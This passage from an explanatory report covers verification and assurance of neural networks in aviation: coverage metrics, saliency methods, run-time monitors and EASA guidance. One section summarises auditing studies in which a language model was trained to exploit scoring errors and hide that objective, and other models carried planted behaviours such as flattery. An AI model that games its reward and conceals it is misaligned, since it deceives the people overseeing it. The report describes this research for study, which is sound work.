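An exact comparison also needs a reference that uses the same number formats and order of operations. A model running in PyTorch on a graphics processor will usually not match a C program on a flight computer exactly, so a team could compare in two stages. It would first compare the trained model with the generated C program on a workstation, using a tolerance such as the 0.008 that Valot and colleagues calculated. It would then run the same C program on the flight computer and require its output to match the workstation's bit for bit. The second stage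 only works if both machines round in the same way, use combined multiply-and-add instructions in the same places and use the same approximations for functions such as exponentials. Any difference in that stage would then point to the compiler, the hardware or their settings.

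## Can examining the network's internals replace reading its code?

A generated C program can be easy to follow line by line, but nobody can tell from reading it what the weights do. Engineers might learn some of this by examining the network instead of its code. Vidot and colleagues reach this idea because a trained model lacks the trace links that explain ordinary code. They expect that developers of the more critical functions will have to explain the model in some other way.

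### What "development explainability" asks for

EASA, the European aviation regulator, takes a similar view. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes explanations by who needs them. A pilot needs a short explanation in time to act on it. *Development explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need far more detail about how the model works internally.

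EASA expects these explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, support the "absence of unintended behaviours", and help detect leftover bias "in the trained and/or inference model". The "and/or" seems to let developers explain the trained model but not the deployed one, although other parts of EASA's guidance cover the conversion between them.

The concept paper leaves the choice of method to the developer and gives a few examples for image networks, such as pictures of what a network's filters respond to. It also calls explainability impractical without sound evidence about the data, the training and the tests, so EASA wants both. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed new issue of the paper, which extends the guidance to more techniques and more automated systems. Goodloe is more doubtful about the whole approach. He writes that technical details help developers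 debug a network, but "it is not clear how it impacts assurance".

### Counting the neurons that tests activate

One of the proposed methods adapts code coverage. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage in 2017 as a measure of how many of a network's nodes, or neurons, the tests have activated:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test / all neurons

Layers can work on very different scales, so testers first rescale each layer's outputs for each input, making the lowest 0 and the highest 1. With a threshold of 0.5, two tests are enough to cover the three-node smoke network:

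| Readings | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Rescaled | Covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.56, 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0.56 | 3 of 3 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the same tests cover only the first node.

This measure would have helped with one fault that code coverage missed. If a conversion tool changes the last weight from 1 to 0.1, the third node stays at zero in both tests, so only 2 of the 3 nodes are covered. No pair of ordinary readings can get that node past the threshold, because its output is never more than a tenth of the first node's. A tester who had recorded full coverage on the trained model would notice the difference, although comparing the outputs would reveal the fault more directly. The measure would not have helped with the false alarm for negative readings, because the network reaches full coverage before anyone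 has tried a negative number.

On larger networks, neuron coverage is at least harder to satisfy than code coverage. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, the ten random inputs that ran every line of code activated at most about a third of the neurons, and only 0.3% in one image classifier. Neuron coverage also reflects differences between tests. Two pictures of the same handwritten digit shared, on average, about 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, while two pictures of different digits shared only 46.

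However, neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold and the network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly full neuron coverage, and reports that unusual behaviour can still occur after coverage reaches 100%.

### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

The evidence is mostly negative. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard attack programs, which alter an image slightly until a network gets it wrong, to also activate more neurons. They used these programs to generate 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage (the share of neurons activated) and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Test sets with higher coverage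 also tended to contain less natural images. All the errors came from deliberately altered images, so the study is weaker evidence about faults that occur in ordinary use.

Other studies also question whether high coverage helps find faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from the deliberate search for errors and had little to do with high coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares seven coverage measures in 210 configurations and concludes that they are "not a good indicator of fault detection". A replication study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reports that coverage-driven methods were less effective at uncovering defects and improving robustness than gradient-based methods, which calculate how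 small changes to an input would affect the network's error.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that applying a threshold to a neuron's output discards most of the information in it. The paper proposes a measure called NLC, which instead calculates how widely the outputs in a layer spread and how they vary together. The paper reports that NLC correlates with a test suite's ability to reveal faults.

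But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a measure of spread can fall when testers add tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, even though the testers have checked more behaviour. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first, because all four count, but stays at 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

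The newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested coverage on language models by comparing two kinds of small change to a text. One kind, such as misspelling "How" as "Htow", left the model's answer unchanged, while the other, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne", made the answer wrong. Both raised coverage, but the changes that caused errors added only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. On BERT, an older language model, the original texts already gave 100% coverage at a low threshold. Coverage was better at recognising variety, distinguishing more varied sets of tests from less varied ones in 26 of 33 configurations.

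Neuron coverage is a reasonable way to notice that a set of tests is too uniform, but a poor way to find behaviour that nobody requested. When tests leave a line of code unexecuted, an engineer can read the line and ask who wanted it. The engineer can't do the same for an inactive neuron, because nobody specified any of the neurons. The engineer can only look for an input that activates it, and must then still judge whether the network's answer is right.

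Testers can measure coverage on the trained model or the deployed one, except where fused layers no longer produce each neuron's output.

### Marking the inputs that drove an answer

Attribution methods divide a network's output among its inputs. SHAP, one of the methods Vidot and colleagues describe, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings.

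Take the smoke network with readings of 0.7 and 0.2, which gives an output of 1.4. To find each detector's share, start with both readings at zero and switch them to their real values one at a time, in both possible orders:

| Order | First detector adds | Second detector adds |
|---|---|---|
| First detector, then second | 1.4 | 0 |
| Second detector, then first | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.2 |

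The first detector accounts for 1.2 of the output and the second for 0.2. For the false alarm at −2 and −0.5, the same calculation attributes the whole output of 1.5 to the first detector. An engineer who saw this would rightly ask why a reading of −2 should count as smoke, but only after finding the false alarm.

There are too many pixels in an image to test every combination, so SHAP estimates the shares. Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an image and fits a simple formula to how the model's score changes. The result is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that apparently mattered most.

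Such maps can reveal a mistake that people overlooked. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After seeing LIME's maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The ten predictions included a husky in the snow that the classifier had called a wolf, which gave the students a useful example.

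### Do the maps depend on the model?

A saliency map can look convincing just because it outlines the object in the picture. Vidot and colleagues describe two tests for this, both from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and the other retrains the network on randomly shuffled labels. Either change destroys what the network had learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be an explanation of what the network had learned.

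Some popular methods failed. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's later layers, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, did change, and so did Grad-CAM maps. The failures matter for implementation too, because a map that barely changes when the weights are randomised is unlikely to show that a conversion tool has rounded them badly.

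A method that passes these tests may still not be useful for finding unexpected behaviour. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted clues, then tested whether explanations would reveal the clues to someone who didn't already know them. The methods they tested were ineffective at this, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a clue when it did not. Snow is an easier case because anyone can recognise it once the map highlights it.

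Engineers can apply LIME and the general form of SHAP to the deployed model, since both need only inputs and outputs. They could use either method on the trained and deployed models with the same image and check whether the highlighted area shifts. Gradient-based methods are less convenient because a program built only to compute outputs normally has no code to compute gradients. Engineers usually run these methods on the trained model in the training framework, so the results don't reflect any changes a compiler makes later.

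### Finding features inside the network

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason counting neurons gives so little information. Newer methods look for *features*, patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something a person can recognise.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, use features to improve on neuron coverage for language models. They give the model a small set of harmful requests, record its internal values, and use a statistical method to find the main directions in which those values vary. They then score any new request x along each direction:

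score = v · (h(x) − average)

Here h(x) is the list of internal values for the new request, the average comes from the original harmful requests, and v is the direction. If the difference from the average is (1, 2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Coverage rises when the tests activate these directions in new ways. In the experiments, it rose for good sets of harmful requests but rose little for harmless or repetitive ones. Neuron-level measures failed to separate the two.

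This measure is more meaningful, but it depends on knowing what to look for. The directions come from harmful requests that the testers chose, so the method could easily miss an unwanted behaviour unrelated to those requests.

A *sparse autoencoder*, which doesn't need such a list, is a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People, or another AI model, label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Investigators can read the labels for anything odd, so they have a chance of finding a behaviour they had not imagined.

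### Experiments with planted behaviour

Researchers have tested whether examining a network's internals can reveal unwanted behaviour by hiding such a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed errors in the program that scores answers during training. For example, the model had learned that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. It had also learned not to admit this.

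Four teams investigated the model without knowing what hidden objective the researchers had planted in it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders' features contributed. An aviation team would normally have both the weights and the data, so the result is more encouraging for such a team than for a customer of an online service.

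AI investigators have done less well on the same problem. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent that could question the model and examine its features found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many separate investigations raised this to 42%.

In *AuditBench*, a larger test from 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped their AI investigator, but it did best with tools that only generated varied questions and analysed the answers. On this evidence, examining features can supplement testing but not replace it. The results also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a success rate for one kind of planted behaviour may not apply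 to another.

Each of these experiments had something to find, so the success rates don't show how confident engineers should be when they find nothing, or how often they would suspect a harmless model. The experiments also used language models, whose features are easier to label because people can read the texts associated with each one. Labelling the features of a network that estimates an aircraft's weight from sensor readings would probably be harder.

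### Comparing a model before and after a change

Investigators who have an earlier version of a model can compare the two versions to find what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this for language models given extra training on a narrow subject. They fed the first few words of unrelated texts to the original and retrained models and subtracted one set of internal values from the other. When they added this difference to the model's internal values as it wrote, it produced text resembling the extra training material. An AI investigator that could see these results identified the subject of the training much more reliably than one that could only question the model.

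This could reveal a change that nobody suspected, because the investigator does not have to guess the subject beforehand. But the trace came partly from training on one narrow subject, and it largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the extra training.

Engineers could make the same subtraction between a trained model and its deployed version. But the planted behaviours in these experiments all came from training, and implementation faults may look different. A compiler bug that puts eight values in the wrong order would probably disturb many features at once, and a back-to-back test would already detect it from the outputs. Comparing features might be more useful for quantisation, where engineers expect small differences everywhere and need to know which ones matter. If the feature for low sun on snow had weakened much more than the others, they would know which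 images to test next. As in a layer-by-layer comparison, the deployed program would have to record its internal values without changing how it calculates them.

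## Can a system be kept safe if unintended behaviour remains?

Proofs, comparison tests and examinations of a network's internals can all miss unintended behaviour. Engineers can instead assume that some of it remains and design the rest of the system to limit the harm. In *run-time assurance*, a simpler component monitors the system and takes control from the network before it does something dangerous. Engineers can also run two differently built networks and accept an answer only when they agree.

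Both approaches respond to the deployed model's behaviour, so they can work whether the fault came from training or from a compiler. Both require a definition of "dangerous" that a computer can check.

### Taking control away in time

A run-time assurance system has four parts: the network, a run-time monitor, a fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that puts either the network or the fallback in control. Suppose a network flies an aircraft that must stay above 10,000 feet. The fallback is a short program that pulls the aircraft out of a descent and holds it level.

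The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft reaches 10,000 feet, because the fallback needs room to pull up. Suppose it takes one second to act, including the wait for the monitor's next check, and then slows the descent by 20 feet per second every second. For an aircraft descending at v feet per second:

height lost = v + v² / (2 × 20)

| Current height | Rate of descent | Height lost | Lowest height | Can the network stay in control? |
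|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,500 ft | 100 ft/s | 350 ft | 10,150 ft | Yes |
| 10,500 ft | 200 ft/s | 1,200 ft | 9,300 ft | No, and it is already too late |

The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still save the aircraft, not just whether the aircraft is safe now. It also needs some margin, since the network might steepen the descent before the next check.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this condition in general form. A program simulates the fallback from the aircraft's present state and calculates:

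margin = the smaller of (the lowest safety margin during the manoeuvre) and (the safety margin of the state in which it ends)

The end state matters because an aircraft that clears the floor but then stalls is still in danger. If the fallback can hold the aircraft in a safe end state indefinitely, the aircraft can stay safe starting from any state with a margin of zero or more.

Aircraft had this kind of protection before anyone proposed it for neural networks. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on military jets predicts when an aircraft will hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that this system uses no machine learning. The paper describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, and the industry standard ASTM F3269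 as the first set of recommendations for doing so.

### What engineers still have to prove

Engineers no longer have to show that the network always gives good commands. They have to show that:

- the monitor detects every dangerous situation early enough;
- the fallback keeps the aircraft safe from any state in which it might take over;
- the switch always works, and the network cannot interfere with it, for example by overwriting its memory or using up the processor's time;
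- the sensors and the simulation of the aircraft are accurate enough for the monitor's predictions.

The monitor, fallback and switch can be ordinary software, so the traditional checks work on them. A requirement might say that the fallback shall take over whenever the predicted lowest height is below 10,000 feet. The code could be:

```
if (lowest_height < 10000)
    use_fallback = 1;
```

A reviewer can match these lines to the requirement, and would find no requirement for a forgotten workshop switch among them. Structural coverage is also useful again. A careful reviewer might also notice that if a failed sensor makes `lowest_height` NaN, the comparison is false and the network stays in control. Writing the condition as "unless the height is at least 10,000" fixes that.

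A team could then retrain its network or switch compilers without invalidating the safety argument, provided the monitor and fallback remained adequate. According to Cofer, one aim of ASTM F3269 is to let developers of unmanned aircraft update a complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle.

### What can a monitor watch?

Cofer lists four things that a monitor can check. Three of them have simple counterparts in the three-node smoke network from earlier sections:

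| What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|
| The network's inputs | A smoke reading of −2, which no working detector would report |
| Its internal values | The third node is active while the first is at zero, which never happens with ordinary readings |
| Its outputs | An output of 4, when readings between 0 and 1 can give at most 2 |
| The state of the whole system | An aircraft's height, or its position on the runway |

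The input and internal monitors would both catch the network's false alarm for readings of −2 and −0.5. The output monitor would miss it because the output, 1.5, is within the normal range. An advantage of checking the state of the whole system is that engineers don't need to know how the network fails.

Cofer's team used that kind of monitor in a demonstration of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using camera images, and three monitors estimated the same distance in other ways. The preferred monitor used satellite navigation, the second detected the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third used motion sensors when neither of the others was available. A program selected the most reliable estimate and then let the aircraft continue normally, slowed it down or stopped it. Slowing down shortened the stopping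 distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some unnecessary stops.

The researchers used formal specifications to generate the selector and the program that issued these commands, with proofs that both were correct. They then deliberately used badly trained networks. One had been trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. Cofer reports that the system stayed safe despite the network's defects.

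### A test on a fighter jet

A proof about a fallback depends on how well the simulated aircraft matches the real one. Singletary and colleagues tested this on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. Their system supervised a human pilot who was told to try to break the limits. The test is relevant to neural networks because the system had to handle dangerous commands without information about what caused them.

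The system blended the pilot's commands with the fallback's, and gave the fallback more weight as the aircraft approached a limit. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards forbidden airspace, but the aircraft kept flying parallel to the boundary. The system also enforced upper and lower altitude limits.

The measured load factor (the g-force on the aircraft) slightly exceeded its limit in some tests. The system limited the *commanded* load factor, and the aircraft overshot the command because its response was more complicated than in the simplified model. An extra margin could prevent this. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. All the guarantees depend on the simplified model, and the flights are evidence that the model was good enough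 for these manoeuvres on this aircraft.

### The collision-avoidance flight

Collins Aerospace and Boeing applied run-time assurance to a neural network that plans a route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It takes eight measurements as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. A program uses the network's commands to build a route of 20 waypoints covering the next 400 seconds.

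In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft had started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network needed a safety layer. The live demonstration took place near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021, with a Cessna Caravan.

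Cofer describes the safety layer. When an alert warned of a possible conflict, the neural network and a separate backup planner each proposed a route. The safety layer predicted the path of the other aircraft and the test aircraft's path under each plan, then assessed whether the two would stay far enough apart. A selector sent one of the plans to the autopilot. With an invented minimum separation of 2,000 metres, the assessment might look like this:

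| Time from now | Separation under the network's plan | Separation under the backup plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5,000 m | 5,000 m |
| 120 seconds | 3,100 m | 3,600 m |
| 180 seconds | 1,700 m | 2,400 m |
| 240 seconds | 2,900 m | 3,300 m |

The selector would reject the network's plan because of the third row. It would do so whether the problem came from poor training, a rounded weight or a compiler bug.

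The researchers tried encounters from different directions, a moving storm, an intentionally defective network, and a case in which the system replanned to extend the period it had assessed. Cofer's slides do not specify which of these cases took place in flight, or how often the selector chose the backup.

According to the abstract of Cofer's talk on the demonstration, run-time assurance served to "guarantee the absence" of unintended behaviours. That seems too strong, because the layer can prevent only unintended behaviour that would bring the aircraft too close together, and only if its predictions are right and the backup plan is safe. It would not stop the network from choosing a needlessly long detour. The predictions also depend on what the other pilot does. Osipychev and colleagues trained and tested the network against an aircraft that never changed its intended course, and a monitor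 built on the same assumption would be wrong as soon as the other pilot turned.

In separate work, Cofer and his colleagues analysed the network with a verifier called Marabou. They proved that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor could reject that plan even if nobody had discovered the flaw, but at such a short distance the backup planner might have no safe route either. Proofs can therefore help engineers decide how early a monitor needs to act.

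### Two networks that read airport signs

Dmitriev and colleagues developed a Level C sign reader with no separate fallback controller. They designed it to warn the crew or brake automatically in dangerous situations, such as when an aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. Two networks detect signs at the same time, and a monitor compares their outputs.

| | First network | Second network |
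|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions, then classifies them |
| Main image-processing part | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python and PyTorch |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements specify different processors. Because the monitor is meant to catch errors in either network, Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network needs to meet only Level D for the whole system to meet Level C.

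The second network and the monitor substitute for evidence that the developers could not produce. In the paper's table of objectives, this argument applies to four objectives: the two tracing objectives described earlier, test coverage of the low-level requirements, and statement coverage. The total in the paper's summary is five. The fifth is probably the analysis of how parts of the code exchange data and control, but according to the table, engineers can do this with traditional methods.

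The monitor passes on the first network's answer if both networks report the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 15 high, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other:

overlap = shared area / total area = (20 × 15) / (600 + 600 − 300) = 300 / 900 = 0.33

The monitor would accept this, because its threshold is 0.32. Two boxes can be half a sign apart and still count as agreeing. That may not matter if the system only needs to know which sign is ahead, but it would if the system used the box to estimate the aircraft's distance from the sign.

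The developers chose a threshold of 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time, not because a larger disagreement would be dangerous. They based it on test images for which they report an average overlap of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The reported standard deviation must be wrong, because scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.66 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47. The threshold may still be right, but readers cannot confirm it from these figures.

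The second network reached an average precision of 100% on its own test images. The study does not report how often both networks were wrong about the same sign, which is the most important number for this design. The team tested only the trained models, so the study provides no evidence about implementation faults.

When the networks disagree, the monitor marks the output as invalid. This is safe if the pilot is looking at the signs anyway. If the crew relies on the warning, losing it just before a runway could be dangerous. A system that taxis without a pilot would need another way to stop safely.

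### When there is nothing to check against

A monitor for the smoke network could warn the crew whenever the higher reading is 0.5 or more. But that rule does everything the network is meant to do, so engineers could keep the monitor and remove the network. The tasks that need a network are often those for which a monitor is hardest to write. Cofer raises this potential problem, asking whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network.

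Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish between monitoring actions and monitoring perception. Given a pedestrian's position, a conventional program can check whether a self-driving car's planned path would hit them. But if the program relies on the same neural network as the planner to detect pedestrians, and the network misses one, the program will approve the path even if it would hit the pedestrian.

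Even detecting a person may not be enough to prevent a collision. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" and never determined where she was going. A monitor that relied on predicted paths would have had no path to check.

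Some systems avoid the problem because the monitor has its own reliable source of information. An aircraft can check its position against a boundary using ordinary navigation equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task. For example, a driverless shuttle on a separate track would not need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic.

### False alarms

For many other tasks, an independent monitor has to be crude. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can stop a car from hitting something ahead, but it does not address every kind of accident, and braking unnecessarily can cause one. A monitor that checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 will interrupt the system about once every three hours.

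Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. They can also delay the intervention as long as possible. The ground-collision system on military jets acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with a mission. Acting this late requires accurate predictions, because little time is left to correct a mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, a second AI system with different perception software could change lanes early to avoid an obstacle, so that the emergency brakes would seldom have to act. The safety argument would rely on the simple braking system, and the second AI system would only have to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.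 They also propose several simple monitors for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for heavy traffic. Another component would then have to recognise the conditions and choose the right monitor.

### Failing together

Two networks provide much less protection if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose each gives a wrong answer on one image in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on one image in 100 million:

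1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

But suppose some images are hard for any network, so that when the first network is wrong, the second is also wrong 1% of the time. Both are then wrong on one image in a million, 100 times as often as if their errors were independent. Testing is a poor way to rule this out because, by the 3/N rule, engineers would need 300 million independent images without a joint failure to support the figure of one in 100 million.

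Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have no feasible way to validate full independence and no strong reason to expect it, although they can establish modest confidence. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which dragged them several yards. Two development teams could easily both leave such an event out of their training data. Using two flight simulators for the sign reader reduces the chance of shared errors in the images, but both simulators may fail to show how a real sign looks when dirty or half covered by snow.

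Joint failures matter most when the wrong answers match. The monitor can detect a disagreement if only one sign network reports a sign, but if both miss it, their outputs match and there is no disagreement to detect.

Shared input code can also make both networks wrong in the same way, as it can in back-to-back testing. In the sign reader, both networks receive images from one camera. If the code that prepares the images crops them 20 pixels too far left, both networks will draw their boxes 20 pixels out of place, and the boxes will overlap as much as before. The second network gives no protection against such a mistake, and the study left the preparation code to ordinary engineering methods.

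A shared model compiler creates a similar risk. Two networks with different designs and training data may both use an operation that the compiler translates incorrectly. Their wrong answers will often differ, so the monitor will suppress the output and the system will merely be unavailable. But if the bug makes both networks miss faint signs, the monitor will not detect the error. Dmitriev and colleagues reduced this risk by using MATLAB for one network and PyTorch for the other. Converting both networks to ONNX and compiling them with the same tool would remove much of that benefit.

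## What evidence do aviation regulators accept instead?

Before an aircraft can carry a neural network, a certification authority has to agree that the evidence for its safety is good enough. The European regulator EASA and the US regulator FAA both accept that the traditional checks are insufficient for machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wrote general guidance first and planned to approve applications afterwards, while the FAA works out what it needs from individual projects. Neither had final rules by autumn 2026.

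### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of the code, the equipment and the whole aircraft. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean added a second V for learning, making the diagram a W.

*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) describes the two halves of learning assurance. In the learning half, engineers write requirements for the network, collect data, and train and verify the model. In the implementation half, they turn the trained model into software or hardware, verify the result and integrate it into the system. Verifying the model both before and after conversion tools change it helps engineers tell a training fault from an implementation fault.

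De Cacqueray and colleagues, who work at Airbus Defence and Space, illustrate the learning half with a hypothetical network that finds aircraft approaching a tanker to refuel. One chain of requirements runs as follows:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | Work in clear and cloudy skies |
| Network | Work on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons |
| Data | Each of those four conditions makes up 25% of the training images and of several test sets |

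These links extend only to the images, not to the weights. They also depend on correct labels. In this example, engineers label the lighting in each image by its average brightness, but the tanker flies over both sea and desert. This method might label an image of pale sand under cloud "sunny", and the records would then show a balance of lighting conditions that the data do not have.

### EASA's objectives for implementation

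EASA's 2024 concept paper contains twelve objectives for implementation, as well as one for optimisations that developers make between training and implementation. The most relevant are these:

| Objective | What the developer should do | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| LM-06 | "document any model optimisation that may affect the model behaviour", and assess its impact | Quantisation changes a weight from −0.2 to −0.25 |
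| IMP-04 | Ensure that each conversion or optimisation is "identified and validated for its impact on the model behaviour and performance" | An optimiser silently upgrades a model's file format |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no step "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" | A compiler puts eight values in the wrong order |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the deployed model | Two mathematics libraries round differently |
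| IMP-08 | Evaluate the "performance of the inference model based on the test data set" | The deployed model is less accurate than the trained one |
| IMP-11 | Test the deployed model against its requirements, on the target hardware and with representative sensor connections | The input code does not convert percentages to fractions |

EASA sorts optimisations by their effect. If one changes the model's behaviour or performance, developers must take it back to the learning half and verify the altered model there. During implementation, they may use only optimisations that leave behaviour unchanged within a tolerance they set beforehand. EASA lists fixed-point arithmetic among the permitted ones, although it also gives quantisation as an example of something that may change behaviour. Which group a particular version belongs to presumably depends on the tolerance, which separated the 16-bit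 and 12-bit versions of Valot and colleagues' aircraft-weight estimator.

IMP-06 covers only the properties that the team has defined. Suppose the trained model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images, and the deployed model is wrong on a different 100. Both are 99% accurate, so a team that defined only accuracy would find no change. To detect the 200 images that the models label differently, the team would have to require the same label on every image.

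EASA expects developers to need specialised techniques for IMP-06, such as formal methods (mathematical proof). But in its guidance on robustness, it says that formal methods currently seem limited to "local evaluations". It also mentions a simpler way to show that properties have been preserved, by running the same test data and obtaining the same results. Developers would probably have to rely mainly on this comparison for a large image network.

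The test data should also cover every pair of values from different parameters of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is specified to work. Suppose there are four parameters (weather, height of the sun, ground surface and distance), each with three possible values. They form 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair. Testers would have to include low sun on snow, which even a million random images might hardly contain, but they could still leave out low sun on snow in fog. A single image of a pair would also be little evidence of how often the model fails under those conditions.

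EASA relies on existing standards such as DO-178C for the deployed program's code, so developers still trace and review its loops and memory management. The agency notes that graphics processors will need new guidance, partly because their timing can vary.

One of EASA's objectives still seems to be based on the assumption that each function has its own part of the program. EASA wants developers who buy a ready-made model to analyse its unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. In ordinary software, an engineer can often disable the code for an unused function. But a network that recognises both runways and vehicles may use many of the same weights for both. The engineer can block the "vehicle" output, but the features behind it will still influence the runway output.

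### From guidance to rules

EASA can apply the concept paper to individual projects, although it is not law. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a requirement for cases that existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA wrote it for small aeroplanes after receiving a proposal to embed a neural network in a system it was certifying. It requires the applicant to show that it meets every applicable objective in the concept paper's previous issue.

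In November 2025, EASA published draft general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal covers unintended behaviour and the handling of data from outside the intended domain. It would forbid AI systems from learning in operation and initially limit how critical they may be. Organisations would also have to monitor their systems in service and keep traceable records.

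The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this standard would exclude most neural networks, however well they performed in tests.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on the proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that it was planned for 2026. Comments on the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper closed on 12 August 2026.

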